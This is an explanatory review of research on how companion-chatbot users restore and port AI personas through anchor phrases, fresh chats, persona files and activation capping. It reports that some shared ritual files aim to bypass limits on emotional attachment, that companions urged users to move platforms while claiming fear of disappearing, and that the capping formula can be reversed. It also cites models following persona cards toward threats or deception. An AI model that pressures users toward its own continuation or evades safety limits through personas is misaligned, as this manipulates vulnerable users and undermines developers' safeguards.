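Much of the teaching among users happens in ordinary discussion. Lee and colleagues used software to sort 2,000 Reddit threads by topic and placed 385 under technical practices and advice. Of these, 156 were about experiences with different models and moving between platforms, 72 about memory and continuity between chats, and 46 about system prompts and custom instructions. Only 22 were mainly about customisation and recovery guides. The software's labels matched a human's in 78% of a 50-thread sample, so the smaller counts are approximate. Technical threads made up a growing share of discussion after GPT-5 was released.

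Experienced members write tutorials for newcomers and share instructions and "anchoring/ritual files", some designed to get around limits on emotional attachment. Interviewees tended to prefer private or invite-only groups because they feared harassment, so researchers reading public forums such as Reddit probably see only part of this exchange.

Companions give advice too. P2 and P11 said their companions had asked them to create memory documents, and the companions of P3, P9 and P11 wrote such documents themselves. Many participants said their companions encouraged a move to another platform, and P3's companion said it was "afraid of disappearing". A model playing a devoted partner may well produce such a plea because it suits the character, though users often took this behavior as a sign of self-preservation. The model also generates advice on restoring a persona the same way it generates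 its other replies, and neither study checked whether that advice was sound. More of this advice may circulate than public posts show, because r/MyBoyfriendIsAI requires posts outside designated threads to be at least 95% human-written.

A similar prompt-sharing culture has grown up around AI fortune-telling in China. In *Divination by Prompt*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) analysed 232 posts and 23,340 comments on Xiaohongshu about using the chatbot DeepSeek for divination, and interviewed 26 users and six professional diviners. For most topics, between 10% and 25% of comments asked for, shared or discussed prompts. People begged for the exact wording behind a good reading, and those who had it posted it for others to copy. *Understanding Fortunetelling with Large Language Models in China* (2026), which covers 1,045 posts from Xiaohongshu and Weibo, also documents prompt-sharing. One commenter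 in the DeepSeek threads told a frustrated user to "keep correcting and refining it", nearly the same advice users give on r/MyBoyfriendIsAI.

The comparison is useful because it shows that users can trade many prompt templates and be satisfied with the results even when the method doesn't work. No prompt can make a chatbot read someone's fate, yet about 43% of the comments expressed belief in the readings, while 18% expressed disbelief and the rest were neutral or unclear. Li and colleagues attribute the apparent accuracy partly to the Barnum effect, the tendency to find vague statements personally revealing, and partly to people remembering and posting about the readings that seemed right. When a reading failed, users could blame the prompt and go on trusting the method.

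Companion users have better evidence in one respect, because a prompt really can change how a chatbot talks, and they can see the change on the screen. But deciding that a companion is "back" involves some of the same judgement as deciding that a reading was accurate. Users know what they hope to find, and can overlook a wrong detail if the tone is right.

Some people who used DeepSeek for fortune-telling tested it by asking the same question in separate chats. They got contradictory answers and warned others. Some also compared several models. Companion users could adapt the repeated-question test by sending the same opening message in several new chats and counting how often the companion's familiar manner appears.

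### What the forums leave out

Someone whose ritual fails has little reason to write a guide to it, and other members have little reason to upvote it if they do. Pataranutaporn and colleagues could retrieve only top-ranked posts, from a forum that openly welcomes positive accounts of AI relationships. They acknowledge that people who had bad experiences and left may be missing. Lee and colleagues reduced the bias toward popular posts by collecting new ones as well. But their survey respondents were mostly content, averaging 18 out of 21 for relationship satisfaction. People who had tried to restore a companion, failed and given up were probably less likely to answer.

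Posts also disappear. *"Death" of a Chatbot* retrieved 6,255 posts from r/MyBoyfriendIsAI in January 2026, and 1,500 of them (24%) had been deleted or removed or contained no text. In r/Replika the share was about 75%. Some of the missing or empty posts may have been pictures without captions, and nobody knows how many of the others described failed repairs.

That study did find failures among the posts that remained. One user repeatedly loaded archived conversations, letters and memories into a chatbot, expecting the companion to "glitch, and die again", and called the cycle an addiction. Another had only "partially" brought a companion back on Gemini. The researchers read about 800 posts to understand how people made sense of a loss, so the study shows that such failures happen but not how common they are.

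They also noticed that people who blamed the platform tended to believe the companion was intact behind the restrictions, and kept looking for a fix. People who thought the companion itself had changed rarely described trying to restore it. The success stories therefore come mostly from users who already believed the original companion still existed, and they may be readier than others to accept the result as that companion.

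Even a complete and honest set of reports wouldn't show what would have happened if users had done nothing. A chatbot's replies vary from one chat to the next, and people try a fix when the replies are at their worst, so the next few will often be better whatever the user does. The provider may also have changed something in the meantime, or the service's own memory may have supplied the missing details.

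The user with the tea ritual also recommended backups, a custom GPT and retelling in the same post. If they were using all of these methods, any one could have carried the companion over to GPT-5. It is also possible that none did, and GPT-5 may simply have responded well to this person's way of writing. Testing the ritual's effect would require comparing new chats with and without it, preferably with a judge who didn't know which were which.

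## Do reminders, anchor phrases and fresh chats work?

Reminders can bring back a persona for a while, and a fresh chat can remove whatever displaced it. Researchers have shown this mainly for the default assistant and for invented characters, in coding sessions and simulated conversations. It is less certain that these methods restore a companion, because companion users usually want to move a model away from its default persona.

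### Anchors and restarts in practice

An anchor phrase can be as short as a name. *How to Prepare for Chatbot Upgrades*, a user's advice page, recommends a "summon phrase". The writer uses "Zai", which "re-centers our conversation" and brings back the tone the writer likes. Some of the people Lee and colleagues interviewed had more elaborate anchors, such as an imaginary place they and the companion kept returning to.

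Some people start a new chat on a schedule, whether or not anything has gone wrong. In *Rob and Lani's Guide*, Rob describes opening a new session with a companion called Lani every day and following a set routine. Others find that their companion doesn't reappear in a new chat. In *How do your AI companions "come back" in new Chats?*, one user's companion said it could feel "the new room" and see the door but could not get through. A commenter replied that a new conversation takes the AI back to being "just ChatGPT". Another had solved the problem with Pinecone, a database service that software can use to look up saved text.

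Lee and colleagues suggest that an anchor phrase ties the companion to a stable representation inside the model, but this is untested. A simpler explanation is that the phrase puts a reminder of the character at the end of the conversation, where it may have more influence than instructions from much earlier. Research on why personas fade gives this explanation some support.

### Why a persona fades

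A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. As it writes each new token, it gives every earlier token an attention weight, and the weights add up to one. A persona description at the start of a long chat therefore shares that total with everything written since.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, tested whether older models keep following their system prompts during a conversation. They had two copies of a chatbot talk to each other, each with its own prompt, such as to always reply in French. At each round they swapped in a test question and used a short program to check whether the answer still followed the prompt. Across 200 conversations, LLaMA2-chat-70B followed its prompt noticeably less within eight rounds. It also began to follow the other chatbot's prompt, which it could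 only have picked up from that chatbot's messages. A companion might similarly pick up some of its user's manner.

The researchers then measured how much attention a smaller model paid to its system prompt. For a prompt of n tokens, they added up the weights on those tokens as the model wrote token t:

π(t) = α(t,1) + α(t,2) + … + α(t,n)

This share stayed roughly level while the model was writing a reply, then dropped sharply between turns. In Li and colleagues' simplified mathematical account, the model's own text stays close to what the prompt set up, while the other speaker's text adds new material that dilutes it. They showed only that attention and obedience decline together, and they present a causal link between the two as a hypothesis.

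Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Personas?*, followed assigned characters for much longer. They gave seven models eight fictional roles, including HAL 9000 and Michael Scott, and continued each conversation past 100 rounds. Some conversations consisted of questions about the character, such as its favourite book, and others of ordinary requests, such as a recipe for shortbread. They cut each conversation at ten points and tested the model's behaviour at each one.

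The characters faded in both kinds of conversation, and in most respects they faded faster when the requests were ordinary. The models' replies became more like those they give without a persona, rather than erratic, and the number of word patterns that distinguished the two fell by 41%. None of the conversations filled the model's context window, so a persona description can lose influence while the model still has all of it. Larger models stayed in character better, but even the largest drifted somewhat. Some characters may also be easier to maintain. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) cites an experiment with GPT-3.5 in which some personality profiles stayed more consistent than others.

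These results offer some support for retelling and rituals, which keep the conversation on the companion. The companion will probably fade sooner if the user also asks it for recipes and spreadsheets. But the conversations were artificial, and the characters were famous enough that a model could draw on plenty of training text about them, which it couldn't do for a private companion.

The fading also changed what the models would refuse. When asked how to stage a massacre for a television show, Gemma 3 27B answered in character at the start of one conversation about the character, but refused after 102 rounds. Overall, the models became more likely to refuse harmful requests in both kinds of conversation. In conversations about the character, they also became more likely to refuse harmless ones. A companion user who got such a refusal might well blame a new filter, but in this experiment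 the model and its instructions stayed the same.

### Measuring distance from the Assistant

A companion chat differs from a shortbread recipe in another way, because emotional talk can move a model away from its default persona. The best evidence comes from Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, who looked for the default persona in the internal activity of three open-weight models: Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. Open-weight models are ones whose weights anyone can download, so researchers can record what happens inside them. The procedure had five steps:

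1. The researchers listed 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and used Claude to write five system prompts for each. They also prepared 240 questions that different characters would answer differently.
2. Each model answered every question under every prompt, which produced 1,200 replies per role. It also answered the questions as its normal self.
3. Another model judged whether each reply really played the role, and the researchers discarded those that did not.
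4. They averaged the model's internal activity over the remaining replies, which gave a list of numbers, or vector, for each role.
5. They subtracted the average of the vectors for fully played roles from the average for the default assistant.

The result is the Assistant Axis:

v = mean(default assistant) − mean(roles)

A reply's position on the axis shows how close the model's activity is to its usual state as an assistant. The researchers also looked for the main ways the roles differed, without specifying which one was the default. The largest difference ran from characters such as bards and ghosts to evaluators and consultants, with the default assistant close to the second end. This difference was very similar in all three models. *Many Are My Names* (2026) has since built a comparable axis to study how individual features affect a model's persona, and adds a control for features that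 merely happen to point the same way.

Lu and colleagues then tracked the models through simulated conversations of up to 15 turns. Three other AI models played the user, and the models under study had no system prompt. The models under study stayed close to the Assistant when helping with coding and writing. They moved much further away in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical ones about AI, whichever model played the user. They tended to be far from the Assistant when the user disclosed emotional vulnerability, asked for a particular literary voice or pressed them to describe their own experience, and close to it when the user asked for checklists, technical explanations or practical advice.

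In one conversation, a simulated user expressed growing attachment to Llama, which had no instructions to play a companion. Llama first said that its main purpose was to help and answer questions, but later told the user, "I've never interacted with anyone like you before".

Moving away from the Assistant doesn't guarantee the right companion, though. The axis measures distance from the Assistant but reveals little about which character has replaced it. An angel and a demon, for instance, are about equally far away. The finer differences between characters also varied more from model to model than the main difference did, which is a problem for the idea that an anchor reaches a stable representation after an update. A new model may well have a similar broad division between assistants and other characters, but the pattern behind one companion's humour could be different or missing.

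### What one message can do

A regression in the same study is directly relevant to anchor phrases. Lu and colleagues converted 15,000 user messages per model into numerical summaries of their meaning and tested how well a message predicted the model's next reply. The latest message predicted the reply's position on the axis well, with an R² (the share of variation a prediction accounts for) between 0.53 and 0.77, but it hardly predicted the change from the previous reply's position, with an R² of 0.10.

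The researchers conclude that a model's position depends most on the latest message, and less on where it was before. This suggests that a well-chosen phrase could bring a persona back quickly, even after a long detour, but that the effect could disappear just as quickly if the next message is about a mundane task such as a spreadsheet. In one conversation, Qwen had taken on the role of a criminal, and a series of ordinary questions about investing gradually brought it back to the Assistant's range.

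A message could still move the model despite the low figure. Suppose someone spends ten turns talking about a breakup. A position far from the Assistant can be predicted from each message, but the position barely changes between turns, so there is little change to predict. The size of any change also depends on the model's previous position, which can't be fully inferred from the latest message.

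The high figure also needs careful interpretation, because a message often reflects the conversation before it. A message about a software bug, for example, usually comes from a conversation about software. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that messages depend on the conversation around them. To separate the message's influence from the conversation's, a researcher would have to send the same messages, including a phrase that interrupts the topic, after different conversations.

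### A tested anchor

Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) did something close to this in *CONTEXTECHO* with coding agents, AI systems that write and run software over many steps. They collected 57 real sessions, most of them software work, and copied each one at several points. They asked each copy an unrelated question, such as "What's your favorite programming language and why?", and then discarded the copy, so the question could not affect the original session. For comparison, they asked the same question after meaningless filler of the same length.

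Another model scored the answers from 0 to 3 for how closely their manner matched a standard assistant's. A model scored high if it said it had no preferences and low if it enthusiastically chose Python. In one representative session, 17 of 23 models scored at least 0.30 points lower when the same question followed the real conversation than when it followed the filler.

The size of the effect is uncertain. Across all 57 sessions, the average gap for Claude Sonnet 5 was about 0.17 points, and it was indistinguishable from zero when the researchers combined the scores of two judge models. In a September 2026 extension, the gap varied widely among newer models, from almost none for GPT-6 to 0.16 points for Claude Fable 5.1 and 1.20 points for Claude Opus 5.

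To reverse the drift, Ding and colleagues inserted an anchor of about 78 tokens, made up of two user messages, each followed by a scripted reply. The first message told the model that it was an AI assistant with no aesthetic preferences, no experience of continuity between sessions and no "relational opinions about the user". The second asked for one-line commands and gave an example. The anchor brought nearly all the models close to the top score.

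Further tests on Sonnet 5 help explain why the anchor worked. Without an anchor, the average score was 1.54. Unrelated exchanges in the same format, such as converting kilometres to metres, raised it to between 1.90 and 2.16. The anchor raised it to 2.91, and stating the anchor's instructions twice, at the start and again just before the question, raised it to 2.99. So any short, orderly exchange gave part of the benefit, but most of it came from the anchor's content.

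A companion ritual might also work partly because it interrupts whatever was going wrong. Users could check this by replacing the ritual with an equally short exchange about something else. If the companion returns just as often, the ritual's wording probably has little effect.

The effect also lasted, with Sonnet 5's score still close to the top about 100 assistant messages after the anchor. A reminder of the session's original goal, by contrast, lost most of its effect. On four Anthropic models, the anchor worked somewhat better in the conversation than in the system prompt. This helps companion users, who can type an anchor phrase into any chat but cannot edit the provider's system prompt.

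The test was easy, however, because the anchor included a statement that the model had no preferences, and several of the questions were about its preferences. A high score therefore shows that the model could follow a recent instruction, which is useful but is weaker evidence that a whole character has returned. The researchers also didn't measure whether the anchor changed the model's position on the Assistant Axis, so the result doesn't confirm Lee and colleagues' explanation.

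Companion users also want the model to speak as someone who remembers them and has opinions about them, whereas this anchor told it to deny both. The anchor restored a persona that developers had trained into the model, in sessions mostly about code. A companion's anchor has to restore a character that exists mainly in the user's text, often during the kind of emotional talk that shifts models less predictably. A single word such as "Zai" also contains much less information than 78 tokens, and can probably restore a particular character only if the model has other text that connects the name to that character.

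### Reminding a model of an assigned character

*Prompting Against Persona Drift* (Leins, Haase and colleagues, 2026) offers a closer comparison for companion users. It tested reminders of a character that the model would not play by default. Four models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, played a student with ADHD telling a friend about the school day, in 1,200 conversations of 28 turns each. After every four turns, four AI judges who had not seen the persona description rated the student's symptoms from 0 to 54.

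Without reminders, the average score fell from 27.5 to 7.6, which means the character had largely lost its defining traits. The researchers varied what a reminder contained and when the model received it. The short reminder was an instruction to remember the persona and continue in a way that reflected it. The full reminder repeated the whole description. The third kind was a correction of two to four sentences, written by a separate model after it compared the student's recent behaviour with its behaviour at the first rating.

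| Reminder | Timing | First score | Last score | Reduction in rate of decline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 27.5 | 7.6 | None |
| Short reminder | Fixed | 26.9 | 10.9 | 22% |
| Short reminder | After detected drift | 26.6 | 10.6 | 27% |
| Full description | Fixed | 26.3 | 13.2 | 35% |
| Full description | After detected drift | 26.2 | 12.9 | 38% |
| Specific correction | After detected drift | 26.6 | 18.9 | 87% |

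The last column covers only the period when reminders could have an effect. Much of the decline came earlier, so the score fell noticeably even with specific corrections. Every kind of reminder slowed the drift without stopping it.

In the experiment, sending reminders only after signs of drift worked no better overall than sending them on a fixed schedule, even though it usually led to more reminders. By the time the system detected a problem, the character had already changed. People who use an anchor phrase only when a companion seems off are doing something similar, while Rob's daily routine is closer to a fixed schedule.

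The success of specific corrections is more relevant to folk steering, because users make them too. Telling a companion that a reply was "too sterile" names a particular fault, which may help more than repeating a phrase. But most users can judge only from memory and saved chats, whereas the model writing the corrections had ratings of 18 separate behaviours. Leins and colleagues also tested specific corrections only together with drift detection, and have not yet established which part of the method made the difference.

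For the student with milder symptoms, short reminders did not clearly slow the drift, while the full description did. This could matter to people trying to recover something subtle, such as a companion that has become slightly less poetic. The evidence is tentative because the difference between the two kinds of reminder was not statistically significant when this student was analyzed alone.

The benefit also faded between reminders. On the fixed schedule, the score fell by an average of about five points over intervals without a reminder and changed by less than one point over intervals with one. Part of that difference comes from the steep decline before the reminders began. The researchers also removed each reminder from the conversation after a single reply. A companion user's anchor phrase stays in the chat, as the anchor in the coding sessions did, so its effect might last longer, but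 nobody has compared the two directly.

Two other experiments had similar results. Li and colleagues found that repeating the system prompt before the user's messages helped most in later turns, although it used much of the context window and lowered the model's score on a general knowledge test. In *AI YOU Town*, Lin, Dai and colleagues (2026) built a system that periodically refreshes a summary of a persona. Over 100 turns, it kept most of the models they tested closer to their personas than a single prompt at the start did. The system also had other memory features, so the refreshed summary may explain only part of the improvement.

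### What a fresh chat changes

A fresh chat removes the earlier conversation that competes with the persona description. In the experiments with fictional characters, models were generally most in character at the start of a conversation. Someone with a good persona file can return to that point by loading it into a new chat. So Rob's habit of starting a new session every day makes sense even if nothing has gone wrong.

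Without a persona file or stored memories, a fresh chat mostly restores the default assistant. Ding and colleagues found that answers were about 0.7 points more assistant-like with no earlier conversation than after a real coding session. An engineer would probably welcome that, but it would leave a companion user further from the character they wanted.

Restarting may also help only briefly. In one coding session examined more closely, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had drifted from its usual manner at the first step. Sonnet 4.6 took until about step 25, and Opus 4.1 showed no clear drift in 1,500 steps. Across the 57 sessions, drift appeared early and did not keep growing. If companions behave similarly, how long a restart helps may depend more on the model than on the length of the previous chat.

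Some services use compaction to continue a long conversation without a restart, replacing its older parts with a shorter version. Ding and colleagues examined 169 such events and found that the gap from the assistant's normal manner changed by an average of only 0.03 points, so compaction neither reset the drift nor made it noticeably worse. A companion user who asks for a summary and pastes it into a new chat might carry over some of the unwanted manner, particularly if the summary copies the model's recent style. A persona file written when the companion still sounded right may be safer.

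### Control inside the model

Reminders and fresh chats work by changing the text a model reads. Developers can also change how the model processes that text. Li and colleagues proposed a method that increases the system prompt's share of attention from π to π^k, where k is between 0 and 1. With k at 0.5, a prompt that would have received 4% of the attention gets 20%. The method kept the model closer to its instructions without using extra space in the conversation, but stronger settings reduced its general performance.

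Lu and colleagues developed a method called activation capping, which stops a model from moving too far from the Assistant. At each selected layer of the model, they adjust its activity as follows:

h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here h is the activity at that layer, v is the Assistant Axis scaled to length one, and ⟨h, v⟩ is the current position along the axis. The threshold τ is the lowest position allowed. If τ is 5, the formula moves a position of 3 up to 5 and leaves a position of 7 unchanged.

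The researchers set the threshold at the 25th percentile of positions they had recorded across many replies, which was close to the Assistant's average. They applied it to 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80. On prompts that used a persona to get around safety limits, harmful replies fell by nearly 60%. Scores on tests of instruction following, knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence did not fall overall.

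Capping also changed conversations that resembled companionship. In one, a simulated user withdrew from other people, and Qwen promised, "I will be with you forever". Given the same messages with capping, Qwen still offered comfort but encouraged the user to connect with others. In the conversation where Llama had claimed a special bond, the uncapped model went on to encourage suicidal thoughts, while the capped one recognised signs of serious distress. These are individual cases with simulated users, but they show why a developer might want to limit the drift that some companion users enjoy.

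Moving a model along the axis doesn't always change how it talks. Ding and colleagues pushed Qwen 3 32B back towards the Assistant after a coding session. Its internal position recovered as intended, but its answers did not become more assistant-like, and their average score fell slightly. Ding and colleagues changed only one layer, whereas Lu and colleagues had found that capping needed several layers to be useful.

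Users of ChatGPT or Claude cannot apply either method, because the company runs the model and users can only send it text. People who run an open-weight model on their own computers can. They could even reverse the cap, by replacing "min" with "max" in the formula, to keep the model away from the Assistant. But that might not bring their companion back, because when Lu and colleagues pushed Llama and Gemma far in that direction, both models began writing mystical, theatrical prose.

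## Can a written description carry a companion to another model?

A user who leaves a service can take text but not the model that wrote it. Porting a companion means moving it to another model or service by copying its persona file and memories. This can work only if that text contains what made the companion recognisable, or if the new model happens to supply the rest. Experiments from 2026 suggest that facts about a character transfer fairly well and its way of talking less well. How the character acts depends heavily on the new model.

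### The Weathergirl method

Weathergirl, in *AI companion porting*, sets out a complete procedure for other users. The writer works in "big tech", has ported companions since 2023, and promises that the method takes about ten minutes and preserves a companion's writing style. It has four steps:

1. The user asks the companion to pretend to be a character and fill in a form, based on their conversations so far. The form asks for five to seven archetypes and then a biography, including the character's name, age, setting, fears, goals, childhood, job, hobbies and pets, and how the pair see each other.
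2. The user changes any questions that don't fit. A robot, for example, has no childhood.
3. The user cuts the answer to under 400 tokens, or asks the companion to do it, and adds a line of memories if there is room.
4. The user saves the result as a text file and pastes it into the new service. On ChatGPT it can go into the custom instructions. On Character.AI, Weathergirl recommends the box for sample chat over the box for a description.

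The example is Weathergirl's own companion, Zeke, whose archetypes include Outcast, Lost Boy, Trickster and Jester. He lives in small-town Michigan in 1985 and has a bobcat he believes is a kitten.

The guide bases its 400-token limit on context windows of 4,000 tokens for a typical chatbot app and 32,000 for ChatGPT. The description would fill 10% of the first and 1.25% of the second. Some current windows are far larger. DeepSeek advertises a million-token context for V4, one of the model families that *ANIMASK* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested on role play, and 400 tokens would fill 0.04% of it. But a service may offer its users less than the model's maximum, so anyone moving to a small app still needs to check its limit.

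Weathergirl also keeps a 65-page version of Zeke. At 400 words a page, it would be about 35,000 tokens, which is more than the guide's figure for ChatGPT but only 3.5% of a million-token window. So space is rarely a problem on the largest models, though a longer file can still lose influence as a chat goes on.

The model may also invent some of its answers in the interview. Weathergirl describes the interview as drawing out what the chats have already made most probable, but the form includes questions about things the pair may never have discussed, such as the companion's car or schooling, and the model will usually answer them anyway. Weathergirl also tells people who have lost GPT-4o that the method should still work if their current model can read the old memories. In that case the new model writes the description, and GPT-4o's manner can influence it only through what the memories preserved.

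A bigger gap is that the form has no question about how the companion talks. It leaves out pet names, typical jokes and sample replies, although Weathergirl expects the voice to survive.

### Do models attach to archetypes?

Weathergirl theorizes that language models attach themselves to literary or Jungian archetypes, and that a combination of archetypes implies a likely biography. Weathergirl bases this on "trial and error" and admits to having no idea why it would be true.

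Lu and colleagues mapped persona space inside models and found that its roles, which include a jester, form an orderly structure. This partly supports the theory. But they did not test whether a description written by one model selects the same character in another, and the fine differences between two witty outcasts may not carry over.

*The Librarian Who Refused to Code* (2026) shows how a biography can suggest behaviour that it never mentions. The researchers gave two models several paragraphs about a research librarian, with no instructions about how to write code, and then set them programming tasks. One model hedged and refused to code, as a librarian might, while the other did not. The researchers had not planned to test for this and noticed it afterwards, but it suggests that two models can draw different conclusions from the same biography.

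One could test the archetype theory directly by porting the same companion three times, using only the archetypes, only the biography, and both. If the archetypes are what make the companion recognisable, the version without them should be noticeably harder to recognise.

### Voice DNA, character cards and lorebooks

The "voice DNA" that circulates on r/MyBoyfriendIsAI describes a companion's style, which Weathergirl's form leaves out. But a description such as "dry and affectionate" could fit thousands of characters, so it is less specific than ten real replies, which show how the companion is dry.

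Role-play platforms have a more developed format, the character card. *Beyond Borrowed Histories* (2026), a study of how to evaluate role play, used 300 cards with fields for identity, personality, speaking style, likes and dislikes, background, current scene, example dialogue and interaction guidelines. Many platforms also support lorebooks, collections of short entries about people, places and past events. The software adds an entry to the prompt when one of its keywords appears in recent messages.

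| Saved text | What it usually holds | When the model reads it |
|---|---|---|
| Weathergirl description | Archetypes, biography and a few memories | In every chat, if the user puts it in custom instructions |
| Voice DNA | The companion's account of its own style | From when the user pastes it until it leaves the context window |
| Character card | Biography, speaking style and sample dialogue | Usually with every reply, near the start of the prompt |
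| Lorebook entry | One person, place or event | When a keyword appears |

These differences affect how a port fails. A lorebook can fit a long shared history into a small window, but the model receives an entry only if its keywords match what the user types. If an entry about a holiday has the keyword "cabin" and the user mentions "that night at the lake", the companion seems to have forgotten the holiday. The model certainly receives Voice DNA at first, but the text moves further back in the context with every message.

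None of these formats can carry a spoken voice. Pataranutaporn and colleagues quote a user who objected to a companion's new "voice, pitch and tone" and added that the companion also seemed to have no idea what their relationship was. A user who moves to another service might lose both the voice and the companion's knowledge of the relationship, and better text could restore only that knowledge.

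### Two people who moved a companion

P11, whose companion moved from ChatGPT to Grok and became "maybe a little less poetic", had one of the better outcomes on record. Vecchione, Ye and colleagues (2026) report a much worse one in *Engagement-Optimized Care*, which followed 18 people in the United States who used general-purpose chatbots for emotional support. One man had spent months building a romantic persona and said that OpenAI's withdrawal of GPT-4o had "lobotomized" her. When he tried to move her to another platform, he got "a xerox of a Xerox" and said it was not the one he knew.

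Both people noticed a change in manner, and they may have differed mainly in how much they minded it. Neither paper reproduces the text the user carried over, and Vecchione and colleagues don't name the second platform. The man may also have made his copy after the persona had already changed, which would fit his description of a copy of a copy. P11 also doubted whether a move would preserve the companion faithfully.

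The model a companion is moved to probably affects how it comes across. People interviewed by Lee and colleagues described Claude as "nice" and understanding but less spontaneous than their companions had been on GPT-4o, and Grok as having a "frat-boy" demeanour. They had different companions and different files, so a manner that several recognised on the same service probably came from the model. Hope may also have influenced their judgement, since many said their companion had encouraged the move.

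### One description on several models

Researchers can run the same description on many models and compare the results, which companion users rarely do. Roytburg and Ippolito (2026), in *Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations*, built simulated social networks of AI agents. Each agent's prompt was close to a persona file with writing samples. It contained a name, a short biography and up to five earlier posts from Moltbook, a real social network for AI agents.

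The researchers rotated these personas among five open-weight models. From word choice alone, a classifier identified the model 92% of the time and the persona 33% of the time. Random guesses would have got the persona right only about 2% of the time, so the descriptions clearly had an effect, but the model was easier to recognise. The model also affected how other agents responded. On average, the same persona drew 23% fewer comments per post on Magistral-Small than on gpt-oss-20b.

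In *Reach Into The CHOIR*, Wigler and Tsfasman (2026) studied models' ideas rather than their wording. They gave each of nine models five personality profiles and had them answer 100 open-ended prompts with ranked lists. A classifier identified the model with 88% accuracy and the persona with 10%, compared with 2% when the researchers shuffled the persona labels. When they compared only answers from the same model, accuracy for the persona rose to 32%, against 20% by chance. The profiles changed which ideas the models listed, but mostly by producing variations on each model's usual ideas.

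Some parts of style may hardly respond to a description. *LLMpedia* (2026) had models write encyclopedia articles under different political personas. The personas changed the content and phrasing, but the mix of function words such as "the" and "of" stayed almost the same, with similarity scores of 0.96 to 0.98 out of 1. Most English prose uses these words at similar rates, so the scores may understate the change. The effect on structure depended on the model. GPT-5-mini gave the same subject very different headings under each persona, while Llama 3.3 70B mostly reused the same ones.

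*Every Model Leaves a Trace* (Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues, 2026) found that paraphrasing a model's text weakens the model's traces but leaves them detectable, even across languages. But a classifier can detect patterns that no reader would notice, so these results don't rule out a port that satisfies its user. The descriptions were also shorter than the records some companion users keep.

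### Knowing the character and acting like it

A companion moved to another model can describe itself correctly and still behave differently. Zhang and colleagues turned 40 stories and scripts into simulated worlds, and six models played the characters from detailed cards. They interviewed each character at five points about its knowledge, relationships and traits. Average scores stayed between 87 and 96 out of 100 on all six models and did not typically decline.

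The researchers also examined 3,846 choices with consequences and checked what the same model would do without the personality in its prompt. For characters that passed the interviews, the choice made without the personality already fitted the card about three-quarters of the time. The card changed how forcefully the character acted, in line with its description, in only 7% of choices on Gemini 3.7 Flash and 16% to 18% on the other models. When a card called for crossing a line, such as by using threats or deception, GPT-5.5 complied 64% of the time and the other five models complied 79% to 87% of the time.

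One character, Isolde Varne, puts her own supremacy above any moral restraint. The model playing her affirmed this in every interview and earned a perfect score, but when her card called for force, it backed down, just as it did without the card. A companion user who checks a port by asking "Do you remember who you are?" could be misled in the same way. The risk is probably greater for a blunt or confrontational companion than for a gentle one, because the models' defaults were more often too cautious for the character than too forceful.

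Kang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition*, tested a change of model directly by loading the same file onto three models. The file described an office assistant that never bends the rules and included three memories of resisting pressure. In all 5,760 runs, including those without the file, the model first made a strong commitment to follow policy. With the file loaded, Gemma 4 31B then broke policy in 2.9% of runs, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash in 5.5% and GLM-5.3-Flash in 6.2%.

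The researchers treat an agent as a combination of a model M, a saved state Σ (the persona and memories) and a format for the interaction P. To test a port, they replace M with M′ and leave the rest alone. They count a difference as drift if it is statistically significant and larger than the variation between two runs on the same model:

|S(M′, Σ, P) − S₁(M, Σ, P)| > |S₂(M, Σ, P) − S₁(M, Σ, P)|

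Here S is the score on the new model, and S₁ and S₂ are scores from two runs on the old one. By this test, Gemma differed from each of the other models, while GLM and DeepSeek did not differ from each other. The differences were small, and the researchers did not correct for making several comparisons. But companion users could do something similar by saving several answers to the same question before changing models, to see how much the old companion's answers already varied.

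The file raised Gemma's compliance by 5.8 percentage points but made no clear difference to the other two models. Kang and colleagues then added a note telling each model that its infrastructure had changed but its identity and values had not, much as a user might after moving a companion to a new model. The note had no clear effect on any of the three.

In *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026) changed one detail of a persona description at a time, such as the person's tolerance for risk, and measured how far the model's preference between two answers shifted. The shifts in one small open-weight model only partly predicted those in another. The median score was 0.47, where 1 is a perfect prediction and 0 is no better than assuming that the detail has no effect. Rewording the prompt also changed the effects, even on the same model, so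 someone who rewords a persona file while moving it to another model is making two changes at once.

### Should users carry a summary or the whole log?

Weathergirl tells people they don't need to move their whole chat log. For basic facts, a short form may well be enough. Goyal and Ray (2026), in *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?*, wrote 48 artificial histories and had two small models, a Llama and a Qwen, store them in different formats. Each model then answered questions using its own records and the other's.

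When the models stored facts in a fixed structure, such as a project, the label "deadline" and a date, it made almost no difference which model had written the record. With free-form notes, inheriting the other model's record raised accuracy by 9.9 percentage points when the move went in one direction and lowered it by 13.3 points in the other. About 80% of the accuracy lost with notes came from information that a model left out when writing them.

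A form with lines for a name, a job and pets resembles the fixed structure, so it may carry those facts reliably, but it cannot hold a fact that has no line. Once a summary has left something out, rewriting the summary won't bring it back. Goyal and Ray tried to repair inherited notes until the new model reached 90% of the accuracy it had with its own notes. They failed in all 48 cases when they worked only from the inherited notes, but with the original history they succeeded in 34 of 48 cases in one direction. So users who port a short description have good reason to keep the full export too, even if they never load it.

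A full log has another advantage, because it contains many examples of how the companion talks. Choi, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *New Model, Old Habits*, switched models partway through series of shopping, travel and search tasks. In one shopping task, a small model that inherited a larger model's history began writing more detailed searches, as the larger one had done. The researchers measured how far a habit carried over:

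π = (new model with old history − new model with its own history) ÷ (old model − new model with its own history)

The same formula could work for a companion. Suppose the old companion used six metaphors per thousand words, and the new model uses two with its own history and five after reading the old log. Then π is (5 − 2) ÷ (6 − 2), or 0.75, so the habit moved three-quarters of the way to the old level. In the experiments, fewer habits carried over when the new model received a summary instead of the full history. *Contagious Fingerprints* (Tian, 2026) similarly found that a model continuing another model's conversation takes on the other model's style, and that paraphrasing the earlier replies removes much of this effect.

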